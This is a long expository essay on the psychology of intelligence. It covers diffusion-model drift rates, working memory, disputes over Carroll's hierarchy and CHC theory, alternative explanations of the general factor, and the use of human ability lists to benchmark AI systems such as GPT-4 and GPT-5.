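Part of Kranzler and Jensen's problem was that they relied on response times. A response time reflects how well a person processes the stimulus, how cautious they are and how quickly they move, and recombining response times does not separate these influences. The diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, is designed to separate them for tasks with two possible answers.

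In the model, a person gathers noisy evidence from the stimulus, and a running total drifts between two boundaries, one for each answer. They respond when the total reaches a boundary. The drift rate *v* is the average rate at which the total moves towards the correct answer. The distance *a* between the boundaries represents caution, because more distant boundaries require more evidence. Non-decision time, $T_{er}$, covers taking in the stimulus and making the movement. If the total starts halfway between the boundaries, the error rate and the average response time are

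$$P_{\text{error}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{va/s^2}} \qquad \bar{T} = T_{er} + \frac{a}{2v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{2s^2}\right)$$

where *s* is the amount of noise, which researchers often fix at 0.1 to set the scale.

Two hypothetical people both need 300 milliseconds for seeing and moving. The first has a drift rate of 0.2 and boundaries 0.10 apart. The second has a drift rate of 0.3 but waits for more evidence, with boundaries 0.12 apart. Both have an average response time of 490 milliseconds, but the first makes errors on 12 per cent of trials and the second on 3 per cent. They would score the same on Jensen's averages, but in the diffusion model the second person's higher drift rate indicates more efficient processing.

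Drift rates correlate across tasks and predict higher abilities fairly well. Goecke and colleagues cite a study in which a drift-rate factor correlated 0.65 with working memory. Drift rates also offer a way around unreliable difference scores. In *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake*, Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024) estimated drift rates for executive tasks and for a separate set of elementary tasks. They used the elementary tasks to control statistically for general efficiency, instead of subtracting an easy condition from a hard one.

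Older people respond more slowly, but *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* found no correlation between age and drift rate on most tasks. In exploratory analyses, overall drift rates rose until about age 30 and then declined until about 60. A comparison between students and pensioners could miss that pattern. Slower responses in old age also don't by themselves show less efficient processing.

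Researchers had usually called drift rate "processing speed". Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, argue that this name is wrong. They used a different model, in which evidence for the right answer and evidence for the wrong one build up separately and race to a threshold. They call the difference between the two rates efficiency. Someone with rates of 4 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one gathers evidence faster overall than someone with rates of 3 and 1, but both have an efficiency of 2.

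They fitted both models to data from about 1,070 young adults, more than 9,000 children aged nine and ten, and 226 people who judged whether a display held many or few asterisks. Drift rate's correlations with efficiency ranged from 0.59 to 0.89, but its correlations with overall speed ranged only from 0.14 to 0.35. In the two larger samples, overall speed explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in every ability measure, while efficiency explained up to about 20 per cent.

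This result fits poorly with the faster-processor account. Weigard and colleagues link efficiency to selecting relevant information and ignoring the rest. That seems closer to executive attention, which Mashburn (2023) contrasted with processing speed as an explanation of intelligence. The result depends on the racing model being roughly right. That model fitted the data well, whereas the diffusion model overestimated accuracy on the hardest task.

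### Complexity and working memory

In the two larger samples, people also did tasks of differing complexity. In the easier version, they judged whether each picture matched a target they had seen at the start. In the harder one, they judged whether it matched the picture two places back. Among the adults, efficiency on the easier version explained 5 per cent of the variance in general cognitive ability, and efficiency on the harder version explained 21 per cent. Among the children, the figures were 15 and 20 per cent.

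Reliability accounts for some of this pattern, at least in reaction times. The average simple time in Der and Deary's study had a retest correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.92 for the four-choice time and about 0.92 for the reasoning test. Correcting the results for the 50-year-olds gives

$$\frac{-0.30}{\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.92}} \approx -0.38 \qquad \frac{-0.47}{\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.92}} \approx -0.51$$

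The gap shrinks from 0.17 to 0.13, so most of it remains.

Goecke and colleagues attribute the effect to working memory, the capacity to keep information available while using it. They argue that a person can maintain only a limited number of temporary bindings, such as which letter is in which position or which key goes with which symbol. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had found support for this in memory for word lists. As the lists grew longer, people increasingly lost track of which word was where and confused the right word with another on the same list, but they very rarely confused it with a word from outside the list.

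Goecke and colleagues tested the idea on elementary tasks by varying the number of bindings. Participants compared two strings on a screen, detected whether items in a remembered string had swapped places, or pressed keys according to an arbitrary code. Each task used two kinds of material and two, four or six items. With letters, increasing the items from two to six raised the average time to detect a swap from 563 to 981 milliseconds and the error rate from 4 to 16 per cent. Drift rate fell from 0.27 to 0.12.

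The researchers then fitted a bi-factor model to the results of 115 people. All the tasks loaded on a speed factor, and the six-item versions also loaded on a binding factor. Separate tasks, in which people kept track of changing letters, digits and symbols, measured working-memory capacity. Together the two factors explained 66.5 per cent of the variance in this capacity, and speed explained almost as much unique variance as binding did.

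The experiment is neat but small for a model of this size. The binding factor was weak in places. The comparison of six-digit strings loaded only 0.15 on it, with a standard error of 0.11, so the loading is hard to distinguish from zero. Both strings stayed on the screen in that task, so it may have required little memory. More items also take longer to look at, so the experiment did not vary only the number of bindings.

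The outcome was working memory, not *g* or reasoning, but other evidence connects working memory to fluid intelligence. In *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer (2013) tested 270 people and found a very strong relation between the two. Their measures of resolving conflict between responses were barely related to working memory. If the binding account is right, elementary tasks predict *g* better as they become more complex, because the added demands resemble those of reasoning tests.

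### Experiments that change speed

Correlations alone can't show that raising someone's mental speed would raise their intelligence. According to Sheppard and Vernon, much of the correlation between speed and IQ comes from shared genetic influences, but genes could affect both without either affecting the other. The direct test is to make people faster and see whether they reason better.

In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) used nicotine patches to test whether faster processing improves intelligence. Each participant received nicotine on one occasion and a placebo on another, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. Nicotine shortened reaction times on Sternberg's memory-scanning task and brought forward the P3, an electrical brain response that accompanies the evaluation of a stimulus. Intelligence test performance did not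 change significantly, and the researchers concluded that this contradicted the theory that speed causes intelligence. They suggested that structural properties of the brain influence both speed and intelligence.

The results are less decisive than the title. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract on the experiment, reports a sample of 47 people. The estimated effect on test scores was 5 per cent of the variance, with a *p*-value of 0.078. The effect on reaction times was 8 per cent, which counted as significant. Even if greater speed does raise intelligence, a modest increase in speed should have only a small effect. Suppose that nicotine made people a third of a standard deviation faster, and that each standard deviation of speed raised test scores by 0.3 standard deviations. The expected gain would be 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.5 IQ points, which an experiment of this size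 could easily miss.

It is also unclear which kind of speed the drug changed. Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* describes a Copenhagen experiment on 24 non-smokers in which nicotine sped up responses but worsened information processing. In Schubert and colleagues' study, the P3 came earlier, so the drug probably did not speed up only the participants' movements. But *g* may depend on the efficiency that Weigard and colleagues measured, and a drug that does not change efficiency would not test that theory.

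Experiments that interfere with working memory have given a clearer result. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, people did a second task while solving Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which they complete patterns of shapes. They solved fewer items when the second task occupied the central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention, but not when it occupied only the stores for sounds or images. Distraction alone would not easily explain this difference, since people had a second task in every version. But the experiment shows only that occupying the executive makes reasoning worse. People could depend on the executive to reason even if differences in its capacity explained little of why some people reason better than others.

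## Disputes over the hierarchy since 1993

Carroll was pleased with the reviews of his 1993 book but complained that the reviewers hadn't told him what was wrong with it, and he eventually published his own critique of it. McGrew writes that detailed criticism by others took about twenty years to appear. By then most psychologists knew the three strata as part of Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which had merged Carroll's hierarchy with Cattell and Horn's theory without settling whether *g* exists.

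### How the theories merged

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory came out of test publishing. In March 1986 Carroll and Horn met the test author Richard Woodcock in Dallas, and the meeting led to a revised Woodcock-Johnson battery, the first individually administered test to follow Cattell and Horn's list of broad abilities. By 1999 Woodcock's team was preparing another edition while the same publisher revised the Stanford-Binet. The two projects shared staff and consultants, who needed a name for the model behind both tests. Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept the combined name. McGrew, who worked on Woodcock's tests and knew both men, compares the result to an arranged marriage.

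The theories differed in four main places.

| | Carroll, 1993 | Cattell and Horn | CHC theory in its early versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | *g* at stratum III | None | Usually at the top, but optional |
| Reading and writing | Under crystallized intelligence | A separate broad ability | A separate broad ability |
| Mathematics | Quantitative reasoning, under fluid intelligence | Quantitative knowledge, a separate broad ability | Both |
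| Memory | Memory span grouped with learning, fluent retrieval separate | Short-term memory separate from long-term storage and retrieval | As in Cattell and Horn |

Carroll gave up some of his arrangement of stratum II, and Horn let his name be used for a hierarchy that most people draw with *g* on top, but neither changed his mind about *g*. Within months, Horn was complaining about the label "Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory", and Carroll was annoyed that it implied a formal union of theories. Carroll and McGrew planned to correct the record together, but Carroll died in July 2003. McGrew now recommends the plural "CHC theories".

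The list of broad abilities has kept changing. One revision split long-term storage and retrieval into learning and fluent retrieval, which is closer to Carroll's grouping. *Giftedness* describes a version with sixteen broad abilities, twice as many as Carroll's. AI researchers have since used lists of this kind for their own tests.

Critics also objected because Woodcock's team designed tests to fit the theory, then cited the test data as support for it. McGrew accepts that this was a fair complaint in the early years, but he cites a later analysis of six batteries and more than 3,900 people, which supported the CHC classification of all but one of 66 tests. That is better evidence than one battery's own norms, although by then several publishers were building tests around the same classification.

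### Horn against *g*

Horn set out his reasons in *Models of Intelligence* (1989), a chapter in a volume honouring his teacher Lloyd Humphreys. He compared *g* in Spearman's theory to a chemical compound such as water, which always contains hydrogen and oxygen in the same proportion. If *g* were a compound, every proper measure of it would contain the same mental capacities in the same proportions. An IQ score is more like a mixture, because the designers of each test choose which abilities to include and in what amounts. Horn thought that treating all these mixtures as one quantity was bad science, and he wrote that the concept of intelligence "has outlived its usefulness".

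He mainly criticized Jensen's practice of taking the first factor from a battery as *g*. One can always extract such a factor, and its size depends on how many similar tests the battery contains. In the six-test battery from earlier sections, every test loads 0.65 on the first factor. Adding four more verbal tests of the same quality raises the loadings of the verbal tests to 0.77 and lowers those of the spatial and numerical tests to 0.53. The "general" factor becomes more verbal even though the test-takers' abilities have not changed.

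Carroll accepted part of this. In *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)* (1995), he warned that a *g* drawn from highly verbal tests may be biased towards verbal ability, and that a good measure needs a suitable variety of tests. He also preferred the Schmid-Leiman method, which calculates *g* from the correlations among factors. In the enlarged battery those correlations are still 0.5, so every test still loads 0.57 on the second-order *g*, however many verbal tests the investigator adds.

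This keeps extra tests of the same kinds from distorting *g*, but it doesn't correct for a poor choice of kinds. Horn's deeper complaint was that nobody knows the full range of abilities that a battery should sample fairly. He mentioned a colleague's suggestion that people might have 800,000 abilities, which he thought was too high but not silly.

In 2004 Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues compared *g* factors from three batteries that the same 436 adults had taken, and found correlations of 0.99 or higher. Horn was right that the mathematics doesn't guarantee such agreement, but he seems to have overestimated how much *g* varies between broad batteries. But the three batteries could still leave out the same abilities, because the psychologists who assembled them had similar ideas about intelligence.

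Horn also argued that his broad abilities develop differently and relate differently to the rest of a person's life. He reported that they overlapped little. In a study of 154 seven-year-olds who had needed intensive care as newborns, he found six factors, and no two of them correlated above 0.39. Fluid and crystallized ability correlated only 0.19.

### Carroll's answer in 2003

Carroll's last published factor analyses appeared in a 2003 chapter whose title includes the claim that the evidence "supports *g* and about ten broad factors". He used sets of 16 and 29 tests from the revised Woodcock-Johnson battery to compare three views. In Carroll's view, *g* stands above distinct broad abilities. In a view associated with the Swedish psychologist Jan-Eric Gustafsson, *g* and fluid ability are the same or nearly so. In Horn's view, there are correlated broad abilities but no *g*. Both sets of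 tests yielded a large *g* with eight or nine other factors below it, and Carroll concluded that Horn's comments were not "a sound basis for denying the existence of a factor *g*".

Carroll was less critical of Gustafsson. After accounting for *g*, the reasoning tests had low loadings on the fluid factor, so he thought fluid ability might simply be hard to measure separately from *g*.

The later analysis of 46 tests, which Carroll and McGrew began weeks before Carroll's death, bears on both disputes. In a bi-factor model that McGrew completed in 2022, 35 of the 46 tests loaded at least 0.50 on *g*. He also fitted a higher-order model, in which fluid ability loaded 0.83 on *g* and crystallized ability loaded 0.89. If fluid ability were *g*, its loading should be close to 1 and higher than the others.

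Those two loadings imply that fluid and crystallized ability correlate

$$0.83 \times 0.89 \approx 0.74$$

which is a long way from Horn's 0.19. The samples differ, since McGrew's was a national sample of adolescents and Horn's a small group with an unusual medical history. The methods matter too. Horn's rotation let tests have small loadings on several factors, which can absorb overlap that would otherwise appear as correlation between the factors. In the six-test battery, loadings of 0.19 on the "wrong" factors did the same work as correlations of 0.5. Confirmatory models usually fix most of those small loadings at zero, and this pushes the correlations between factors up. The true overlap is hard to pin down, but 0.19 looks too low as a general estimate.

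McGrew's higher-order model has nine broad factors, and *g* has to account for the 36 correlations among them with nine loadings. The model could easily fail to fit, so success would be informative. It would show that one number summarises the overlap among the factors well. Horn could accept that, but he denied that the number stood for an ability or a mechanism in the brain, and the 2003 chapter adds little on that question.

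McGrew thinks psychologists should also revisit Cattell's position, which the merged label tends to obscure. Cattell rejected a single *g* but believed that a few capacities, including fluid reasoning, memory, retrieval fluency and speed, limit how the whole brain works.

### Higher-order or bi-factor

Psychologists who accept Carroll's *g* still disagree about where he put it. Most diagrams of his theory show a higher-order model, with *g* acting on tests only through the broad and narrow abilities. In *John Carroll's Views on Intelligence*, Beaujean argued that Carroll's writings fit a bi-factor model better. One example is an imaginary test Carroll described in 1996, on which four factors act independently.

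Beaujean makes a good case about Carroll's final position, but confusion about it is understandable. Carroll's procedure began with correlated factors and ended with uncorrelated ones, and he gave both sets the same names.

The choice affects what a psychologist tells a pupil's parents. Suppose a pupil is one standard deviation above average on *g* and one below average on whatever verbal tests share beyond *g*. Using the rounded weights of 0.71 from the six-test battery, the higher-order model gives a verbal ability of

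$$(0.71 \times 1) + (0.71 \times -1) = 0$$

A pupil with high general ability can have average verbal ability in the higher-order model but a marked verbal weakness in the bi-factor model. Both models predict an average vocabulary score for this pupil, but they define "verbal ability" differently. The bi-factor model separates it from general ability, while the higher-order model does not. A psychologist choosing whom to admit to a literature course would want the higher-order estimate. The bi-factor estimate is more useful for explaining why a bright child reads less well than expected.

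Kan and colleagues report that the bi-factor model fits better in more than 90 per cent of direct comparisons, but this is much weaker support than it sounds. *Are Fit Indices Biased in Favor of Bi-Factor Models* (2015) used simulated data, where the true structure is known, and found that the usual measures of fit tended to favour the bi-factor model even when a higher-order model had generated the scores. These measures usually favoured the correct model when the scores came from a bi-factor model or a set of correlated factors. Kan and colleagues also suggest that neither model may be true, and that the bi-factor model may fit better only because it is flexible enough to match scores produced by a network of abilities that influence one another.

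### How much the broad abilities add

In 2018, Benson and colleagues reanalyzed a selection of Carroll's data sets using confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies a structure first and checks how well it reproduces the correlations. Carroll had worked mainly with exploratory methods, which look for factors without specifying in advance which tests belong to which factor. He had probably extracted too many broad factors in most of the reanalyzed data sets.

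They then asked how much the surviving broad factors contribute to a score, using a family of indices named after the Greek letter omega. For a score that adds up several tests, the index for a broad ability is

$$\omega_{HS} = \frac{\text{variance due to the broad factor, apart from } g}{\text{total variance of the score}}$$

In the six-test battery, the index for the sum of the two verbal tests is 0.39, below the minimum of 0.5 that psychologists who use the index often require before interpreting a score as a measure of the broad factor. Benson and colleagues found that almost all of Carroll's broad factors provided little or no information beyond *g*, and advised psychologists to concentrate on general intelligence when interpreting test scores. Processing speed and visual ability were exceptions. After a correction that replaced most of the values in one table, the article describes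 their figures as relatively high, above those for *g*.

A broad factor can be present even when the index is low. In the invented hierarchy used earlier to illustrate Carroll's method, every loading from test to narrow factor to broad factor to *g* is 0.8. If a broad score is the sum of four tests, two for each of two narrow factors, its variance divides as follows.

| Source | Share of the broad score's variance |
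|---|---|
| *g* | 43% |
| Broad factor, apart from *g* | 24% |
| Narrow factors | 19% |
| Unique to the tests | 15% |

The example was built with a broad factor, but that factor's index is only 0.24. A clinician who read the score as a measure of the broad ability apart from *g* would therefore mostly be measuring something else, though the low index does not show that the ability is absent. On the higher-order reading, the broad ability includes its share of *g* and accounts for 67 per cent of the score's variance, so the score measures it reasonably well. The finding about omega is thus mainly a criticism of how clinicians use Carroll's hierarchy, whereas the finding about too many factors is a criticism of the hierarchy itself.

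Defenders of CHC theory have replied partly by attacking their critics' methods. McGrew complains of researchers who run the same narrow set of statistical procedures on every new test without drawing on theory, and quotes a description of them as "psychometric iconoclasts". Judgement did matter in Carroll's own work, but other people have reason to doubt a factor that only an expert can find.

Prediction is a better defence of the lower factors, since a factor that explains little variance can still matter if it affects reading or arithmetic. Carroll thought these factors were worth studying for their practical importance, whatever their relation to *g*. The largest recent analysis, *Toward a Consensus Model of Cognitive–Reading Achievement Relations* (Robbins, 2025), combined 49,959 correlations among 1,112 subtests from 137 batteries. Cognitive abilities were important predictors of reading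 skills, and the relations held across batteries and samples.

This shows that the abilities predict reading, but the dispute is about what they add once *g* is accounted for. If a model leaves the variance due to *g* in crystallized ability, a strong path from crystallized ability to reading includes the contribution of *g*. An earlier meta-analysis of school achievement, by Zaboski, Kranzler and Gage in 2018, found that *g* was by far the best single predictor. Crystallized ability was the best predictor among the broad abilities, unsurprisingly, since vocabulary and reading tests both draw on knowing words. These findings give teachers a reason to look at particular abilities when they study a particular school subject, but they give much less support for interpreting the whole profile of broad scores that a modern battery produces for each child.

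*Cognitive abilities independent of IQ correlate with regional brain structure* compares abilities to tools, in that people differ in which ones they have and how well they use them. It reports that differences in ability separate from general intelligence correlate with the sizes of brain regions. If this finding holds up, the parts of ability that *g* leaves out are not just noise.

### Verbal, perceptual and rotation

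Benson and colleagues questioned how many broad abilities there are, while Johnson and Bouchard questioned whether Carroll, Cattell and Horn had grouped the tests correctly. In 2005 Johnson and Bouchard used the scores of the 436 adults already mentioned, on 42 tests from the three batteries, to compare three structures: Cattell and Horn's fluid and crystallized abilities, Carroll's three strata, and Philip Vernon's older division between verbal-educational and practical-spatial abilities.

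Vernon's model fitted best, though still not well. Johnson and Bouchard added a memory factor to it and moved some loadings, and found that a few tests that had fitted poorly did much better if mental rotation had its own factor. The final model has four levels: primary traits at the bottom, somewhat broader abilities above them, then three wide factors (verbal, perceptual and image rotation), and *g* at the top. It is called VPR after the three wide factors.

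The VPR model has no separate broad factor for fluid ability. A verbal analogy and a matrix of shapes both require reasoning, but the model groups tests more by their material, so the analogy goes with the verbal tests and the matrix with the perceptual ones. Johnson and Bouchard also objected on theoretical grounds that the fluid-crystallized distinction requires some tests that are equally familiar to everyone and others that are equally new, whereas a puzzle that is new to one person may be familiar to another. Johnson and Gottesman (2006) went further and gave *Clarifying process versus structure in human intelligence* the subtitle "Stop talking about fluid and crystallized".

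Some of the VPR model's advantage came from changes that Johnson and Bouchard made after seeing how Vernon's model failed on the same data. A model adjusted in this way will nearly always fit those data better than unadjusted rivals, so it needed to be tested on other data. In a second 2005 paper, they reported that it again fit better than its rivals, this time on the 60 tests that the Thurstones had given to eighth-grade children. This result is decent support for the VPR model and awkward for CHC theory, but it is not evidence against *g*, which is at the top of both the VPR model and Carroll's.

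### Gould's charge that factors are not things

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a more radical objection in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), a popular history of attempts to measure intelligence. Gould argued that Spearman and his followers had committed the error of reification by extracting a factor from a table of correlations and then treating it as a thing in the head that a single number could measure. He also argued that if Thurstone could make *g* disappear by rotating the axes, without losing any information, then *g* was only one of many equivalent descriptions and had no claim to be real.

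Carroll replied in 1995, after Gould had repeated the argument in a review of *The Bell Curve*. He agreed that factors are not physical things, but denied that factor analysts usually think they are. He compared factors to abstractions such as gravity and mass, which physicists find useful without treating them as physical things. He considered the idea that a factor is a cause "only a hypothesis to be later confirmed or disconfirmed" by other evidence. Factor analysis also cannot show whether a factor comes from genes or upbringing, and Carroll thought Gould was wrong to treat the two as rival explanations when both could contribute.

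Carroll argued that simple structure adds information when choosing a rotation. A number such as 48 is the product of endless pairs of factors, but someone with a reason to prefer certain pairs can narrow them down. If the axes that satisfy simple structure are correlated, a higher-order factor is a sensible way to describe the correlation. Carroll also corrected Gould's claim that second-order *g* rarely accounts for more than a small percentage of the information in a set of tests. He estimated that it accounts for about half of the common variance.

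Carroll has the better case on the size of *g* and on the history, since Thurstone did not abolish the general factor, as the earlier sections showed. But Gould had more of a point than Carroll allowed on the main question, which is whether factors are causes. Simple structure is a rule that the analyst brings to the data, and it cannot show whether a factor is a cause or only a summary. Factor analysts have also been less careful about this than Carroll's defence suggests, and Carroll himself wrote of factors as causes a year later. The right answer to Gould is that the causal claim is a hypothesis, but psychologists who give that answer must take other explanations of the positive manifold seriously.

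### Three explanations without a general cause

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered the first alternative in 1916 and demonstrated it with dice. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, which he later called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. In his account, two tests correlate because their samples overlap, even though no element is general and a person's strength in one does not predict their strength in another.

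Suppose that the elements all vary equally and that test *j* uses a random fraction $p_j$ of them. The overlap between tests *j* and *k* is then $p_j p_k$, and dividing by the spread of the two scores gives

$$r_{jk} = \frac{p_j p_k}{\sqrt{p_j p_k}} = \sqrt{p_j}\times\sqrt{p_k}$$

In Thomson's theory, a test that uses 64 per cent of the elements and one that uses 36 per cent should correlate 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Spearman took this same product rule as the mark of a single common factor. A table of correlations that fits *g* perfectly therefore fits Thomson's theory perfectly too, but each loading is now the square root of the share of elements that the test uses. If elements come in clusters, so that verbal tests mostly draw on one pool and spatial tests on another, the narrower factors appear as well. Horn classed this as a mixture theory, and in his 1989 chapter he complained that almost any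 pattern of abilities can fit such theories.

Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, borrows its mathematics from ecology. Abilities start out independent and help one another to grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an explanation of a reasoning problem, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what a new word means. If $x_i$ is a person's level on ability *i*, $K_i$ is the level it would reach alone, $a_i$ is its rate of growth and $M_{ij}$ is the help it gets from ability *j*, then

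$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\,x_j\,x_i}{K_i}$$

The first term is ordinary growth that slows down as the ability nears its limit, and the second is the help from other abilities. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Take two abilities that each help the other with a strength of 0.2. Someone whose separate limits are 10 and 6 ends up at about 11.7 and 8.3, so the weaker ability has gained more from its stronger partner. Across many people whose limits vary equally and do not correlate at all, the final abilities correlate

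$$r = \frac{2 \times 0.2}{1 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.38$$

Among adults, that looks the same as the effect of a common cause. *g* would then be a by-product of growing up, and nothing in the brain would correspond to it.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's view but more specific about what the tests share. It holds that every test requires processes specific to its kind, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some of a set of executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Different tests use different executive processes, but nearly all demanding tests use some of them.

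The theory also holds that strength in one kind of process cannot make up for weakness in the other. In a simplified version, the probability of solving a verbal problem is the probability of managing its executive part multiplied by the probability of managing its verbal part. Someone with probabilities of 0.6 for the executive part and 0.9 for the verbal part solves the problem with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Perfect verbal skill would raise this only to 0.60, while raising the executive probability to 0.9 would raise it to 0.81. The executive part is a bottleneck, and it limits the person on spatial problems too. This explains why reasoning and working-memory tests tend to load highly on *g*. It also fits the experiments in which a second task worsened reasoning only when that task occupied the central executive.

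### Telling them apart

More correlations from a single testing session won't decide between these accounts, since each can reproduce a positive manifold. Network analysis has the same limitation, although people sometimes present it as an alternative to *g*. It draws a link between two measures when they still correlate after the analyst has removed what each shares with all the others. McGrew applied it to nine measures from 670 young people in the Woodcock-Johnson sample, eight of cognitive ability and one of reading, and 32 of the 36 possible links were above or below zero. But suppose that nine measures all correlated 0.7 purely because of one common cause. Every link would still have a strength of

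$$\frac{0.7}{1 + (7 \times 0.7)} \approx 0.12$$

A dense network is therefore not evidence against *g*. Unusually strong links, such as the one of 0.39 between retrieval fluency and processing speed, are more interesting. But that link may arise because both abilities were measured with timed tests. McGrew treats the network as a source of hypotheses about causes, which seems right.

The accounts do disagree about change.

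| Account | Why tests correlate | Effect of training one ability | Other evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal *g* | One property affects every test | None on other abilities, unless the training changes *g* | A single property whose changes shift all tests in proportion to their *g* loadings |
| Sampling | Tests use some of the same small elements | Gains on tests that share the trained elements | Brain injuries that lower groups of tests according to their overlap |
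| Mutualism | Abilities help one another to grow | Gains in other abilities, appearing over time | Correlations that strengthen as children develop |
| Process overlap | Demanding tests share executive processes | Wide gains only if executive processes improve | Stronger correlations among people with weaker executive processes |

Researchers have begun to test some of these predictions. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues published a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, tested twice about a year and a half apart. Participants who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary, as mutualism predicts. But mutualism also seems to require that the general factor strengthen with age, and Gilles Gignac looked for this in 2014 and did not find it.

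Kievit's result is the more direct of the two, but it is observational, and another influence, such as a good school, could have produced both the high starting vocabulary and the later gains in reasoning. A more convincing test would be an experiment in which researchers teach extra vocabulary to a random half of a large group of children and follow everyone's reasoning for several years. If the taught children's reasoning grew faster, that would be hard to explain with a purely causal *g*. If it did not, the result would count against mutualism, at least for that pair of abilities, but would be compatible with the other three accounts.

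## Human ability lists as tests of general intelligence in machines, 2003 to 2026

Psychologists still disagree about why cognitive abilities correlate, but in a century of debate they have compiled long lists of abilities and developed well-tried tests for each. AI researchers have borrowed the lists, and sometimes the tests, to find out how general a machine's intelligence is.

In 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed "psychometric AI", which would aim to build a machine that does well on every established test of mental ability. In 2011, after IBM's Watson program beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Douglas Detterman, then editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged it to take a new battery of tests, written by psychologists, that would give it an actual IQ. David Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied the next year that IQ tests were not yet suitable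 for machines. They pointed to a small program from 2003 that scored around the human average on several IQ tests but could do nothing else.

A person who can continue a number series can usually also follow an argument and learn a card game, so a short number-series test helps predict how well a person will do many other tasks. The correlations that justify this use of the test were found in people, and there is no reason to expect them in a program written to continue number series.

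### Lists for comparing machines with jobs

In 2021, Songül Tolan and colleagues published a list of fourteen abilities for comparing machines with workers, to study which jobs AI might affect: memory, sensorimotor interaction, visual processing, auditory processing, attention and search, planning, comprehension and expression, communication, emotion and self-control, navigation, concept learning and abstraction, quantitative and logical reasoning, modelling other minds, and metacognition (judging one's own knowledge). They linked 59 kinds of work task to these abilities, and the abilities to 328 AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. This connects a job to AI research even when no benchmark resembles the job. But they measured how much research activity each benchmark attracted, not how well machines scored, so an ability could rank high because many people were working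 on it without success.

The OECD asked what psychology could contribute to its planned comparison of AI with human skills. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, Kyllonen recommended Carroll's broad abilities or their CHC equivalents, because the list was fairly complete and still short enough to use. He suggested adding emotional intelligence and collaboration, which Carroll's data sets had hardly covered.

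He also doubted that every human ability was worth testing in a machine. Memory tests mostly measure recall of arbitrary lists, which technology has made less important, and working memory overlaps heavily with fluid ability. He thought hearing was more a matter of perception. Tests of processing speed are typically easy versions of other tests, so timing a machine on them would add little.

### *A Definition of AGI*

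*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious use of CHC theory so far. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include many well-known AI researchers and McGrew, the main developer of CHC theory. The paper divides general intelligence into ten domains worth ten points each, and memory, hearing and speed account for half of the points. It reports scores for two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

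| Domain | CHC broad ability | A sample test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Crystallized ability | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Quantitative knowledge | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid ability | Infer an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
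| Working memory | Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Long-term storage and retrieval (storage part) | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Long-term storage and retrieval (retrieval part) | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Visual processing | Say which flat shape won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
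| Auditory processing | Auditory processing | Judge whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Processing speed, with reaction time | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities that are scored separately. In reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what somebody else knows or believes) are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. GPT-5 got full points for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half for induction, and none for adaptation, which is tested by card sorting.

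GPT-5 scored 4 for working memory, with full marks for text and all its lost points on sounds, images and combinations of the two. It also scored 4 for retrieval, earning four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently and none of the four for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. At least 12 of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4 come from tests involving sounds or images, which the GPT-4 of 2023 could not take in.

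Many of the tests depart from CHC theory, although the domains follow it closely. Hendrycks and colleagues placed hallucination, an AI problem, under retrieval. Three of the ten visual points are for generating pictures and short videos, and three of the auditory points are for a natural-sounding voice. One sample task is to produce a short video of somebody typing, which few well-educated adults could do from a written request.

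The comparison with a well-educated adult is the weakest part of the design, because nobody gave the whole battery to a sample of such adults. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a score of 100 as belonging to a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain. An ordinary graduate would presumably score lower, and it would be useful to know by how much. The battery specifies tasks rather than fixed questions, so anyone can grade a system against it with the best tests available at the time. This keeps the battery from becoming obsolete, but two graders can reach different totals for the same system.

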